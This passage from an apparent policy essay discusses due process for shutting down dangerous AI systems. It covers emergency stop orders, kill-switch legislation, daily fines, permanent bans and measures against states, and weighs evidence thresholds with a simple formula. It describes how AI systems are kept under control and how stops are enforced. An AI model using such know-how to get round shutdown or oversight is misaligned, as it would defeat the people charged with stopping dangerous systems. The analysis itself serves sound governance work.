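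Even an official who cares only about safety can benefit from calling the target's engineers, because they may know how to stop the system safely. On the night of 5 July 2013, an oil train parked above the Canadian town of Lac-Mégantic was held partly by air brakes, which needed a running locomotive to keep them supplied with air. The locomotive caught fire, and firefighters put out the fire and shut down the engine, as railway instructions directed. The air leaked away, the train rolled into the town and exploded, and 47 people died. Stopping an AI system abruptly could also be dangerous. A hospital or a power grid may depend on an AI model's work, and an AI agent may have sent instructions that other systems will carry out after it stops. The order that grounded the 737 MAX allowed for a similar problem by letting aircraft already in the air land first.

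The slower steps can come afterward. The developer should get the evidence within days, if necessary through a confidentiality ring, and a ruling from an independent panel within weeks. An appeal shouldn't suspend the decision being appealed. The body should also have to preserve the model and its records, as the AI Kill Switch Act would require. Quarantine law follows roughly this sequence, and *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) borrows it for dangerous AI systems that have legal rights. An immediate threat could justify suspending some of those rights, but the decision would be temporary and open to appeal.

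Perez surveyed forty sets of AI rules from five jurisdictions and found none that fully explained when a stopped system may restart. The 737 MAX could fly again only after specific repairs. Similarly, after the export-control letter of June 2026, Anthropic got its models back after training a classifier, a filter that blocked the reported bypass. When the danger is real, requiring a repair is better than setting a fixed end date. But an innocent developer may have nothing to repair, so the panel is also needed.

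Anyone who thinks r is close to zero, or that developers will use any warning to copy their weights, would still skip the call to the engineers. The AI Kill Switch Act has the Secretary of Homeland Security consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, according to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). Neither official consulted would know the model as well as the people who trained it.

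### A fine

A fine for a past violation prevents no harm during the hearing, so h is zero in the rule and the threshold becomes c / c, or 100%. The body should therefore never impose a fine before hearing the developer. The developer can have full disclosure, a hearing and an appeal that suspends payment, provided that interest removes any gain from delay. Arguments for executive discretion are weak here because there is no emergency. Bagley's argument is stronger, because a rich developer can make every fine so expensive to impose that the body settles for less. Limits on the length of submissions and a right to recover legal costs would help.

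Fines for defying an order to stop are different, because they have to grow for as long as the developer defies it. The AI Kill Switch Act would set them at up to $20 million a day, according to Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill*. At the maximum, that is about $600 million a month, six times the profit of a developer that earns $100 million a month from a disputed model. But if obeying cost a developer $2 billion a month, it would save $1.4 billion a month by paying the fine and carrying on. The body would then need a way to cut off the developer's computing power.

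Very heavy daily fines have the opposite problem. In *Ex parte Young* (1908), the US Supreme Court held that a state can't set penalties so severe that companies dare not challenge a law in court. A developer that obeys an interim order while it appeals doesn't face this problem, which is another reason to make the later hearing fast.

### A permanent ban

A permanent ban is never urgent, because an interim order can contain the danger while the body decides. The developer should therefore get every protection before a permanent ban is imposed: access to the evidence, a hearing before people who didn't investigate the case, written reasons and an appeal. The interim order should stay in force throughout. Because delay then harms the developer, the deadlines have to be stricter for the body than for the developer.

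The hard question is the standard of proof. The monthly losses on each side are the same as before, so the rule still gives a threshold of one in six, and the body could close a business that was probably harmless. Many people would accept that for a stop of a few weeks. For a permanent ban, they would want the danger to be at least more likely than not, and the usual way to reach that standard is to keep testing. If the tests never settle the matter, people who fear a catastrophe would keep the ban at a one in six chance of danger, since the public would otherwise carry the risk forever. Their opponents would reply that a government which can close firms on a one in six suspicion will close five harmless firms for each dangerous one, and that this will make investors wary.

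A right to reopen the case narrows the disagreement. New safeguards might make a banned model safe, or new tests might show that it was safe all along. The body could let the developer apply once a year, or sooner with new evidence. This would add little to the body's work and would also correct some bans that were right at first but no longer are.

### A measure against a state

Measures against a state range from a request for an explanation to an air strike, and the rule treats them very differently. Suspending chip exports for a month is close to an interim order because it is quick and reversible, though it harms companies that have done nothing wrong. If the chips aren't about to arrive, the suspected state should get a few days to explain itself before the suspension. Either way, it should get a review soon afterwards by people its accuser didn't choose.

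Force adds a danger that doesn't depend on whether the accusation is true, because a guilty state can retaliate as easily as an innocent one. Let e be the chance that an attack leads to a war as destructive as the catastrophe it is meant to prevent. If L is so large that the other costs hardly matter, attacking before a hearing makes sense only when

p > e / (h × T)

Suppose e is one in 100 and h is still one in 1,000. If the hearing takes a month, the threshold is ten. No probability can exceed one, so no evidence would justify attacking to avoid that delay. Even a certain violation would justify an attack only if the delay would last more than ten months. If the state is so close to a dangerous system that h is one in ten, the threshold for a one-month delay falls to 0.1. The calculation overstates the case for attacking, because it assumes that the attack would end the danger for good.

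A state that wanted to attack would have a strong incentive to claim that h was high. The MIRI draft lets a country with "credible evidence" act first and have the Council review its action later, which leaves the accuser to decide how close the danger is. Posner and Vermeule's case for deference doesn't extend easily here, because they were writing about one government acting for its own public, which would at least weigh the losses on both sides. A government that attacks another country's data centre has much less reason to count the other side's losses.

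Supporters of the draft's approach could answer that no country will sit through a hearing if it believes its survival is at stake, so it would break any rule against acting first. They may be right about the last days before a disaster. For anything slower, the inequality favours a short hearing followed by trade measures. A panel could prepare for the worst case by agreeing in advance what evidence would show that a state was days away from disaster.
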